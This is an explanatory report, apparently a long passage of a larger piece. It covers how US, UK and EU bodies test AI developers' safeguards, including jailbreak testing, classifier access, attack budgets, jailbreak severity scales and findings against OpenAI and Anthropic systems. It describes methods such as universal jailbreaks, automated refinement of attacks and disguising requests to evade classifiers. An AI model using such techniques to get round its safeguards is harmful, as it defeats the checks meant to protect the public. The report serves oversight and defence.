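# Government Testing of AI Developers' Safeguards: What CAISI and Similar Bodies Can and Cannot Verify

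## Who tests an AI developer's safeguards, and under what powers?

Companies that build the most capable AI models also build safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit misuse of the models. Governments worry most about models being used to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. In the United States, the developer decides whether its safeguards are good enough for a release. It knows their weak points better than any outsider, but it has a conflict of interest because a release brings in revenue and a delay helps competitors. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the industry "has been largely entrusted to police itself". In September 2026, President Donald Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

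The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do much of the government testing of AI developers' safeguards. Both employ specialists who test models, often before public release, and both depend on developers for access. Other bodies can hold back a model or fine its developer. In the United States, a different part of the Commerce Department has this power. In the European Union, the European Commission has it and can also test models.

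### Two kinds of test

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that scan requests or answers and block those flagged as dangerous. They may also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns over time, or restrict a model to customers they have vetted.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks, so someone can use it at every stage of a project. This makes it more serious, because building a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps, and a single answer rarely helps much.

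Government testers may test what a model can do or how well its safeguards restrict it. Suppose a model can find a flaw in the software that runs a water-treatment plant and write a program that exploits it. In a capability evaluation, testers give the software to a copy of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed and see whether it produces a working attack. In a safeguard evaluation, they act as attackers against the model with its safeguards on and record how much time and skill they need to get the same program, if they get it at all.

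Neither result can replace the other. A model with weak safeguards does little harm if it cannot write the attack, and strong safeguards may make a more capable model hard to misuse. Officials and companies tend to use "tested" for both kinds of test, so readers cannot tell from an announcement that a government has tested a model whether anybody tried to break its safeguards.

### One centre, three names

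CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, the Biden administration set it up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It never had direct regulatory authority.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's list of the centre's news. He dropped the word "safety" from the name and described the change as a break with the past. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had long imposed censorship and rules "under the guise of national security". He had been blunter at an awards ceremony on 27 May, where he imagined customers wanting somewhere to ask whether anyone had checked a model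 and added "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The centre's third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most people still know it as CAISI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Super Intelligence" became the federal government's preferred term in official documents and communications, as Compton reported for Fox Business in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By the next day, NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. The earliest dated use of the centre's new name seems to be in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026),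 published on 12 October. The centre was therefore probably renamed in the two weeks after the order, and the order is the likely reason.

The Commerce Department hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, according to ABC News. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, Reuters reported, citing the news site The Information.

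### A mandate to test and to promote

Lutnick's statement of June 2025 is still the fullest account of CAISI's purpose. He made it industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. CAISI is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is to compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems. It also writes guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and develops evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

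The last item on the list differs in kind from the others: CAISI is to represent US interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has nearly the same list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

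CAISI measures the dangers of American models and also has a duty to help sell American technology to the world. This combination is not unusual for NIST, which houses CAISI and has always served industry as well as the public. A standards agency that manufacturers distrusted would get little done. The dual role is not evidence that anyone at CAISI has softened a result, but a finding against a large American developer conflicts with one of the centre's stated aims, while a finding against a Chinese developer supports it.

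CAISI's mandate does not contain the word "safeguard", and its duty to evaluate concerns capabilities. When CAISI staff test an American company's safeguards, they seem to rely on the mandate's broader language about security and joint research, and on whatever the company has agreed to.

### What the developers agreed to

The institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST was to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

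Three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, joined on 5 May 2026. The only terms the government has disclosed are in a NIST press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI may evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and carry out related research. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. NIST said the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

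In the same release, NIST stated that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. The total covers assessments made before and after a model's release, and NIST did not break it down by type. NIST also explained that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see the full extent of the risk. Those are the conditions of a capability evaluation. Some of these evaluations may well have been attempts to break safeguards, but little can be inferred from the total about how often CAISI has made such attempts.

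The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the "unclassified evaluations" of the 2025 mandate. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* leads with this change. A tester with a security clearance can compare a model's answer about a weapon or an intrusion with what the government knows, which an outside researcher cannot do. However, other experts may never see the method or the result.

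Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget.

### What US officials can force a developer to do

CAISI cannot block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. Its access depends on agreements with developers, and a company that never signs one breaks no law. If CAISI staff find a way through a model's safeguards, they can tell the developer and other government officials. The developer then chooses whether to fix the problem, delay the launch or go ahead.

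The centre also has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary can reshape it, as Lutnick did. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

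The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) belongs to the same department as CAISI but can impose legal requirements on companies. It administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require a company to obtain a licence before sending controlled goods, software or technology abroad, and in some cases before releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A company that exports without a required licence faces civil or criminal penalties. BIS imposes controls on national security and foreign policy grounds, so it does not have to show that a safeguard has failed or wait for CAISI to test one. In 2026 the department used an export control to restrict Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model whose safeguards CAISI was testing.

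Lutnick's 2025 statement names BIS, a regulator, among the bureaus with which CAISI will "regularly collaborate and coordinate". A developer that shows its model to CAISI is therefore showing it to an agency that will work regularly with a regulator under the same secretary.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the May agreements, Trump signed an executive order that made early government access to new models more formal. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with protecting government networks. Section 3, the part that concerns developers, gave officials 60 days to do two things.

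First, they were to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

Second, they were to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which might be operators of critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order sets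 no minimum period before a model reaches the public.

The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work and consult several parties, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The text mentions neither CAISI nor safeguards. The classified process evaluates a model's cyber capabilities and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. A developer could complete the whole procedure without anyone in government trying to jailbreak the version it means to sell.

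Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers only a narrow assurance, because it limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves departments' existing legal authority, including BIS's export powers. It also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court against the government, so a developer could not use the order to hold officials to the 30 days.

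The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the problem. Outsiders have little chance of judging whether the criteria are too narrow, because the government has not publicly defined a covered model and the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. Mingyan Liu criticises this dual role in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because no outside party can catch errors. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

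### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI is the body most similar to CAISI. It is a research body within the British government's technology department, it tests models with developers' cooperation, and it has no regulatory powers. The two have worked together since CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, including on joint tests of models before release. UK AISI has a larger budget, which pays for more staff and testing time, but a developer could still refuse it access.

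Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the right to evaluate general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission may use it when the documents a provider has supplied are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. It can request access to a model, including its source code, through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The act covers providers that offer these models on the European market, wherever they are based. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

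Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the Commission can follow an evaluation by requiring a provider to reduce a risk, restricting a model's sale or ordering its withdrawal. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A provider can be fined for refusing the Commission access for an evaluation.

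## How does a government team test a safeguard?

UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor have both published guidance on testing safeguards. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published before the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, proposes five steps. Developers should state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan to reassess them regularly, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The American guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), is much longer, and NIST still lists it as a second public draft.

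Both documents are voluntary and are written for developers, but a government team has to go through much the same stages. At each stage, someone makes a choice that can change the result.

### The claim and the attacker

A claim like "Our safeguards prevent cyberattacks" is too vague to test. UK AISI suggests starting from a rule the developer already has, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, and turning it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from using the model that way. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. NIST recommends a fuller description, which it calls a threat profile, covering who the attacker is, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the points where the model would help, and the harm itself.

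In the earlier example of the water-treatment plant, a testable claim might be that a criminal group with two competent programmers, no expert in industrial control systems and one month to work cannot get a working attack from the product. The same safeguards may fail the test if the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, so a developer has an incentive to name a weak attacker. Government agencies can correct for this because they hold sensitive information about real attackers, and NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests having them supply developers with threat profiles. The appendix's examples of non-state attackers range from an organised violent group with some funding to a lone actor with little expertise.

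The testers also need to know which safeguards the claim relies on. UK AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which limit what people can get from a model they can access, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from getting access. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. If a developer relies mostly on vetting its customers, a team that attacks only the classifiers will learn little about how safe the product is.

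### Where forbidden help begins

Most help with cybersecurity is useful to both defenders and attackers, so somebody has to decide which help the safeguards should block. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Sabotaging the water plant's pumps is "prohibited use". Probing the plant's control system for a way in is "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic also intends to block, although security professionals do this for clients every day. Finding a flaw that other models or tools could find is "low-risk dual use", and Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction. Repairing a known flaw is "benign use".

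*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It calls a technique that gets into the safety margin but no further a minor jailbreak.

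Testers have to decide in advance whether a minor jailbreak counts as a failure. It does if a failure is any answer the developer intended to block, but not if a failure is help that could do real damage. Two honest teams using different definitions could therefore report opposite results from the same transcripts.

### Choosing the test requests

Next the team needs a set of harmful requests that the safeguards should block and a set of harmless ones that they should let through. Almost any classifier will catch a blunt demand for ransomware, but a request for one technical step, with no stated purpose, is harder to catch because it looks much like ordinary work. If most of the harmful requests are blunt, the safeguards can score a high block rate even if they miss the harder ones.

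The harmless requests should come from people whose work resembles the forbidden activity, such as the engineers who maintain the plant's software. If the team instead uses requests for cake recipes and holiday plans, it will find almost no false positives and learn nothing about how the safeguard affects the users most likely to encounter them.

Test results can also depend on whether the developer has seen the requests. NIST warns against overlap between training data and the data used in capability evaluations. Safeguard tests carry the same risk, because a classifier may do well on examples it was trained on and badly on new ones. The team should also hold back some harmful requests so that it can later check whether a jailbreak works on tasks it wasn't designed for.

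Some requests are too dangerous to use in a test because a full answer would be a hazard. Testers then use a proxy, a safer task that needs similar skills, such as producing a harmless microbe that resembles a dangerous one. NIST's condition is that the proxy be at least as easy as the real task, so that failure on the proxy is evidence that the model would also fail at the real task. The proxy also has to trigger the safeguards in the way the real task would. If a classifier ignores requests about the harmless microbe but would flag requests about the dangerous one, the test measures the model's skill in biology but barely tests its safeguards.

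### What access adds

The testers could buy access to the public product and face all the same safeguards as an ordinary attacker. They would see whether a request succeeds, but if it were blocked, they often could not tell which safeguard stopped it. The developer might also ban their accounts for trying. NIST recommends that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for red teams.

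Before release, a developer can give testers the launch configuration, the exact combination of model, classifiers, settings and monitoring that the public will get. The developer can then fix any weakness they find before anyone can exploit it. Testers may also receive prototypes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both bodies several early versions of its classifiers. Testing prototypes can reveal design mistakes early, but the results apply to the finished product only to the extent that it matches the prototype.

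A version of the model with reduced refusals lets testers work on one obstacle at a time. Anthropic supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. The unprotected version also shows how the model answers without safeguards. Without that comparison, testers who get a poor answer from a guarded model cannot tell whether the safeguards made it worse or the model couldn't have given a better one.

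Design documents save the testers time. Anthropic gave the teams details of how its safeguards fit together, known weaknesses, internal reports on the safeguards, and its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. Anthropic says this let the teams concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

Anthropic also gave the government testers live classifier scores. A classifier typically scores each message by how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a threshold. An outside attacker learns only whether the message got through. Testers who can see the score also know when a blocked message came close to getting through, so they waste fewer attempts.

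Few outside attackers would have all of this, so a jailbreak that depends on it may make the safeguards look weaker than they are in practice. But a criminal can spend a year on a problem that a government team has three weeks to solve, and NIST suggests giving testers extra access to make up for such disadvantages. It also advises finding the minimum access the team needs to succeed.

Anthropic describes the opposite order, in which testers begin with the unprotected model and work up to more protected versions. That suits a team that wants to find and fix as many weaknesses as possible. NIST's approach is better for estimating how the safeguards would hold up against a particular attacker. Nobody seems to have a reliable way to work out how many hours of testing without live scores equal one hour with them, so a result means little unless the testers state what access they had.

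### Attacking within a budget

The attack budget is the time, skill, access and number of attempts the testers have. NIST advises comparing it with what the attacker in the threat profile would have, but admits this is hard. An organisation may be unable to reproduce a real attacker's resources or niche expertise, and imitating some attacks realistically would be dangerous or unethical.

The team needs to know both how to attack a language model, including getting round its classifiers, and which laboratory instructions matter. An expert in one may know little about the other. A team that lacks either skill will make the safeguards look better than they are. So will a team that does not much care whether it succeeds, which is why NIST recommends a clearly defined goal, a measure of success, and incentives for reaching it. NIST also recommends choosing people who are independent of the developer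 and have no reason to want the attack to fail.

The number of attempts matters because a model can respond differently to the same request each time. Suppose a technique works on 2% of tries and each try is independent. An attacker who makes 50 tries has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^50). If the developer closes the account after five tries, the chance falls to about 10%. The test result can therefore depend more on whether account monitoring was running than on how good the classifier was.

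Anthropic concluded that single evaluations are useful but a long collaboration uncovers more complex weaknesses, because the outside team gets to know the system. At critical periods, Anthropic's staff were in daily contact with the government testers. The company was describing its own partnership and had good reason to speak well of it, but the claim is plausible, since most of its examples are attacks that the testers had tailored to its defences. Such close contact is in tension with NIST's advice on independence, because testers who talk to the developer every day will probably find more weaknesses but may also come to share its view of which ones matter.

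### Grading the answers

When a model doesn't refuse, its answer may still be vague, wrong, or no better than a textbook, so graders need a rule for what counts as help. NIST describes several ways to apply one. For a cyberattack, testers can run the model's program against an isolated copy of the target and see whether it works, which requires little judgment. Questions with known answers are just as easy to grade but cover only a narrow range of knowledge.

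Nobody can safely try out an answer about biological weapons, so a specialist has to compare it with a rubric and judge whether it is precise and accurate enough to be useful to a malicious person. Specialists are scarce, so a team with thousands of transcripts may have another AI model apply the rubric, though NIST warns that this can introduce further error. The safeguards will look weaker than they are if too many answers are graded as useful, and stronger if too few are. It helps if graders do not know whether an answer came from the protected or the unprotected model.

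### Measures of strength

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. It is easy to compute and compare between versions, but it depends on which requests the team uses. It also covers only single attempts, while determined attackers change their approach until something works.

For them, three other measures are more informative. The first is breadth, the number of different harmful tasks on which the same jailbreak works, ideally counted on the requests that the team kept back. The second is the number of expert hours needed to find the jailbreak, a rough measure of the effort the attack takes. The third is the quality of the help, best measured as a fraction of what the unprotected model gives. If the unprotected model completes 60 of 100 tasks and the jailbroken one completes 15, the attacker has got past the safeguards but lost three-quarters of the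 model's usefulness.

The remaining measure is the rate of false positives. A classifier that blocked everything would have a perfect score on the other four.

A block rate can leave out a lot. In an invented example, a developer tries two safeguards on the same model, and testers run the same programme of tests on each.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful test requests blocked | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
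| Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak | 6 | 120 |
| Harmless test requests blocked | 20 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 |

An announcement could say of both safeguard A and safeguard B that they block "95% of harmful requests", but one specialist can break A in a working day and needs three working weeks to break B. The extra time would probably stop an impatient amateur, but it would not stop a well-funded group. B's advantage also lasts only while the jailbreak stays secret. Once somebody posts it online, the next attacker needs almost no effort, and B is no better than A until the developer fixes it.

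B is stronger, but it also blocks many more harmless requests. Suppose the model receives a million requests a day in this field, of which 100 are harmful, and that real requests resemble the test set. Each safeguard blocks 95 of the harmful ones, but A also blocks about 20,000 harmless requests and B about 150,000. Roughly one in 210 of the requests A blocks is harmful, compared with one in 1,600 for B, so staff who review blocked requests for signs of a real attacker have far more to read with B.

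The better choice depends on what the model can do. If the model adds little to the tools criminals already have, B would annoy many engineers for a small gain in safety. But most governments would presumably choose B for a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

### Report, repair, test again

NIST says the record of a red-team exercise should include the risk addressed, the goal, who was on the team and what they knew, what resources, access and time they had, how far they succeeded, and how they interpret the outcome. Readers can conclude little from "testers found no universal jailbreak" alone. Testers also have reasons to withhold details, since a full account of a jailbreak would show others how to repeat it. The British technology trade association techUK (2024) reported that UK AISI would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, publish selected results,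 and avoid labelling systems "safe" or "unsafe".

UK AISI recommends that the developer combine the evidence with its plan for regular reassessment into a written justification, show this to outside reviewers, and possibly publish a redacted version. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of such a document, called a safety case. NIST adds that developers should consider leaving a margin between the risk they have estimated and the risk they will accept, because attackers go on learning after a release. (This has nothing to do with the "safety margin" in Anthropic's classifiers.)

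After testers find a jailbreak, the developer can patch it or change the design that made it possible. Anthropic reports that after government testers found one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A narrow patch will pass the next test if testers only replay the old attack, so they learn more by giving attackers a new budget to look for a way around the repair. NIST recommends considering another round of red-teaming with the new safeguards in place before release.

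The team should also rerun the harmless requests. When Anthropic trained a new classifier in June 2026 to stop a technique that researchers had reported, it acknowledged that the classifier also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Even an unchanged safeguard needs retesting from time to time, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Once testers have found a jailbreak, officials and developers have to decide how much it matters. They had no common way to do so when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic proposed one on 30 June, the day the department lifted the restriction. It argued that without a standard, developers do not know which findings to fix first and governments do not know when to act. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

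- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models. Help that speeds up even experts scores high.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
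- Discoverability is how easily someone could get hold of the technique. It is highest for techniques that are already online.

Anthropic published a more detailed draft after Fable 5 went back on sale in July. The draft converts the four scores into a level on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (no real severity) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Reviewers may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for instance when no repair is possible in the near term or when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

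Because the scale measures gain against existing tools, the same jailbreak can change level over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when by assumption no other tool could, would have scored well above zero. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer would be CJS-0.

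Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a group that pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes a different score, from 0 to 10. How many developers and models a technique affects determines 40% of that score, and the rest depends on how well the technique transfers between subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that worked only on the single most capable model might worry a government most, but it would lose points for its narrow reach under 0DIN's formula, though not under Anthropic's.

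Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations powerful models for cyber defence. All four companies sell AI models, so developers are writing the scale that governments and customers may use to judge them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* points out that the suspension of Fable 5 gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show it had a credible process for handling cyber jailbreaks. The article calls the company's new reporting programme markedly more open than usual, since researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, but notes that the programme has no equivalent for biological and other dangers.

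Some of the drafting choices favour developers. A jailbreak's score falls as rival models catch up, even if the developer has not fixed it. That makes sense if the score measures harm to the world, but much less if it measures how good a safeguard is. Under discoverability, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a developer can lower a score by persuading the finder to stay quiet, even though somebody else may find the same technique the next week. The rule against lowering a level, however, constrains developers. The draft does not settle who decides to raise one.

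Developers also know their systems better than anyone, and a scale they refused to use would do little to help officials. The objection would be much weaker if CAISI, UK AISI or another outside body did the scoring, and if two teams scoring the same jailbreak separately usually gave it the same level.

### Does the help make a difference?

A safeguard evaluation shows what an attacker can get out of a model, but not whether the attacker needed the model's help. In November 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for attacks despite the models' guardrails, as Dille reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026). Measuring how much that adds to the danger would require knowing what plans the same people could have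 written without a chatbot.

Uplift is the difference a model makes to how well people do a task. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, described an uplift evaluation as a comparison with existing tools such as internet search. Researchers usually run one like a drug trial, randomly assigning people to do a task with or without the model and comparing their results. An appendix to AI 800-1 gives examples, including novices using an AI assistant to work through a laboratory procedure. NIST argues there that when a task does not divide neatly between person and machine, only testing the two together gives a directly meaningful measure of their performance.

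On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced SP 2400-801, a draft on evaluating uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It complements an earlier draft, AI 800-2, which NIST introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and which covers tests that software can run and score by itself. Those tests measure only the model, but uplift also depends on the person using it, including whether a novice can understand the model's advice, notice mistakes in it and carry it out.

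Uplift studies can also measure safeguards if researchers add a third group. Suppose 10% of novices complete a safe proxy task with internet search alone, 40% do so with the unprotected model, and 13% with the protected one, which they are free to try to jailbreak. The model's full uplift is 30 percentage points. The safeguards leave 3 of them, or a tenth:

(protected − search) ÷ (unprotected − search) = (13 − 10) ÷ (40 − 10) = 0.1

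An uplift study measures something closer to what a government wants to know than any block rate does. Its result reflects the combined effect of refusals, bad answers and user confusion, and it excludes any benefit from withholding information that anyone could look up. The result still depends on the attacker. If novices fail to jailbreak a model in an afternoon, that is weak evidence about what a specialist could do in a month, so an uplift study complements red-teaming but does not replace it.

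Randomized controlled trials are also slow and expensive. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found methodological problems at every stage. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks. They also include test systems that track versions, which matter because a developer may update a model before a long study has finished. A trial with laboratory work would be hard to complete in the 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 allows.

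## What have published government tests found?

Most of what the public knows about government tests of American AI companies' safeguards comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have described some of the weaknesses CAISI and UK AISI found in their products, but the companies chose which ones to describe. CAISI publishes its own assessments of Chinese models, with scores and test sizes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested four popular chatbots and published the results itself.

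### ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use other software on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published that September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

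OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless. CAISI's team then combined the flaws with another weakness to create an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

This attack would have harmed the agent's own user. The episode is good evidence that CAISI's staff can find flaws that a developer has dismissed, but it has little bearing on whether ChatGPT would help someone build a weapon, because nobody was trying to get dangerous help from the model.

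From May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first in ChatGPT Agent and then in GPT-5. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that did not refuse, and internal policy guidance. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies.

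### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's main classifier system, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. The testers had the generous access described earlier.

The five kinds of finding Anthropic lists include a weakness that let an attacker avoid detection by the classifiers entirely, which the company patched, and the universal jailbreak that led it to restructure its safeguards. The testers also disguised harmful requests in ways the classifiers missed, so Anthropic trained its detection to recognise them. They built further universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences, and the company changed its filters in response.

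The fifth finding was a universal jailbreak. The testers produced it by using an automated system to improve a weaker jailbreak step by step. Anthropic was still using the improved jailbreak to strengthen its safeguards when it published its account in September 2025. If software can do much of the searching, the expert hours needed to find a jailbreak become a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength, because an attacker with few experts can spend money on computing instead.

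The testers found several universal jailbreaks, which is a poor result for classifiers meant to prevent them. But the testers had far more help than a criminal would, and Anthropic does not report how many testers there were, how long they worked or how often their attacks succeeded. It is therefore hard to judge how much protection the classifiers offered against anyone else. Anthropic kept giving the testers access to its latest systems, so they could presumably attack the repairs too, but it does not report the results of any such attacks.

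Anthropic also does not separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's, so it is difficult to compare the two bodies' records on safeguards, which became a point of contention in 2026.

### Why is CAISI missing from the system cards?

A system card, or model card, is a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and testing. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on the news site Transformer, compared the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with the one for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It reported that both cards list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that UK AISI routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies overlook.

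UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. This funding ratio is smaller than the one given earlier because Transformer adds a government technology loan to CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Attacking a safeguard takes many hours of skilled work, and a small team like CAISI's, which also has to assess Chinese models and write guidelines, may not have the time.

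CAISI and UK AISI, which have an agreement to share research and model testing, may also have divided the work. It would make sense for CAISI to concentrate on capability evaluations, especially classified ones, while UK AISI attacks the safeguards. CAISI's mandate also suggests this division. But the division cannot be strict, since CAISI attacked Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and tested Fable 5 in 2026.

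Secrecy could produce the same pattern. The developer writes the card and may have agreed with CAISI to leave some findings out. Classified findings could not appear in a public document.

The cards therefore do not show whether CAISI missed the weaknesses or never looked for them. It would be fair to say CAISI overlooked them if both teams had attacked the same version with similar access and time, and only the other team had succeeded. A short public list of the models whose safeguards CAISI had attacked, with the hours spent on each, would settle much of the question without revealing any jailbreaks.

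UK AISI's entries are easier to interpret, because a vulnerability that a developer admits to in its own card almost certainly existed. They are consistent with the institute's record elsewhere, which includes a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 whose repair it could not verify. But a model whose card lists several UK AISI findings does not necessarily have worse safeguards than a model whose card lists none, because the second model may have had less testing.

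### DeepSeek in 2025

Most of the Chinese models that CAISI assesses are open-weight. The developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. CAISI does not need the developer's permission to test such a model or to publish the results.

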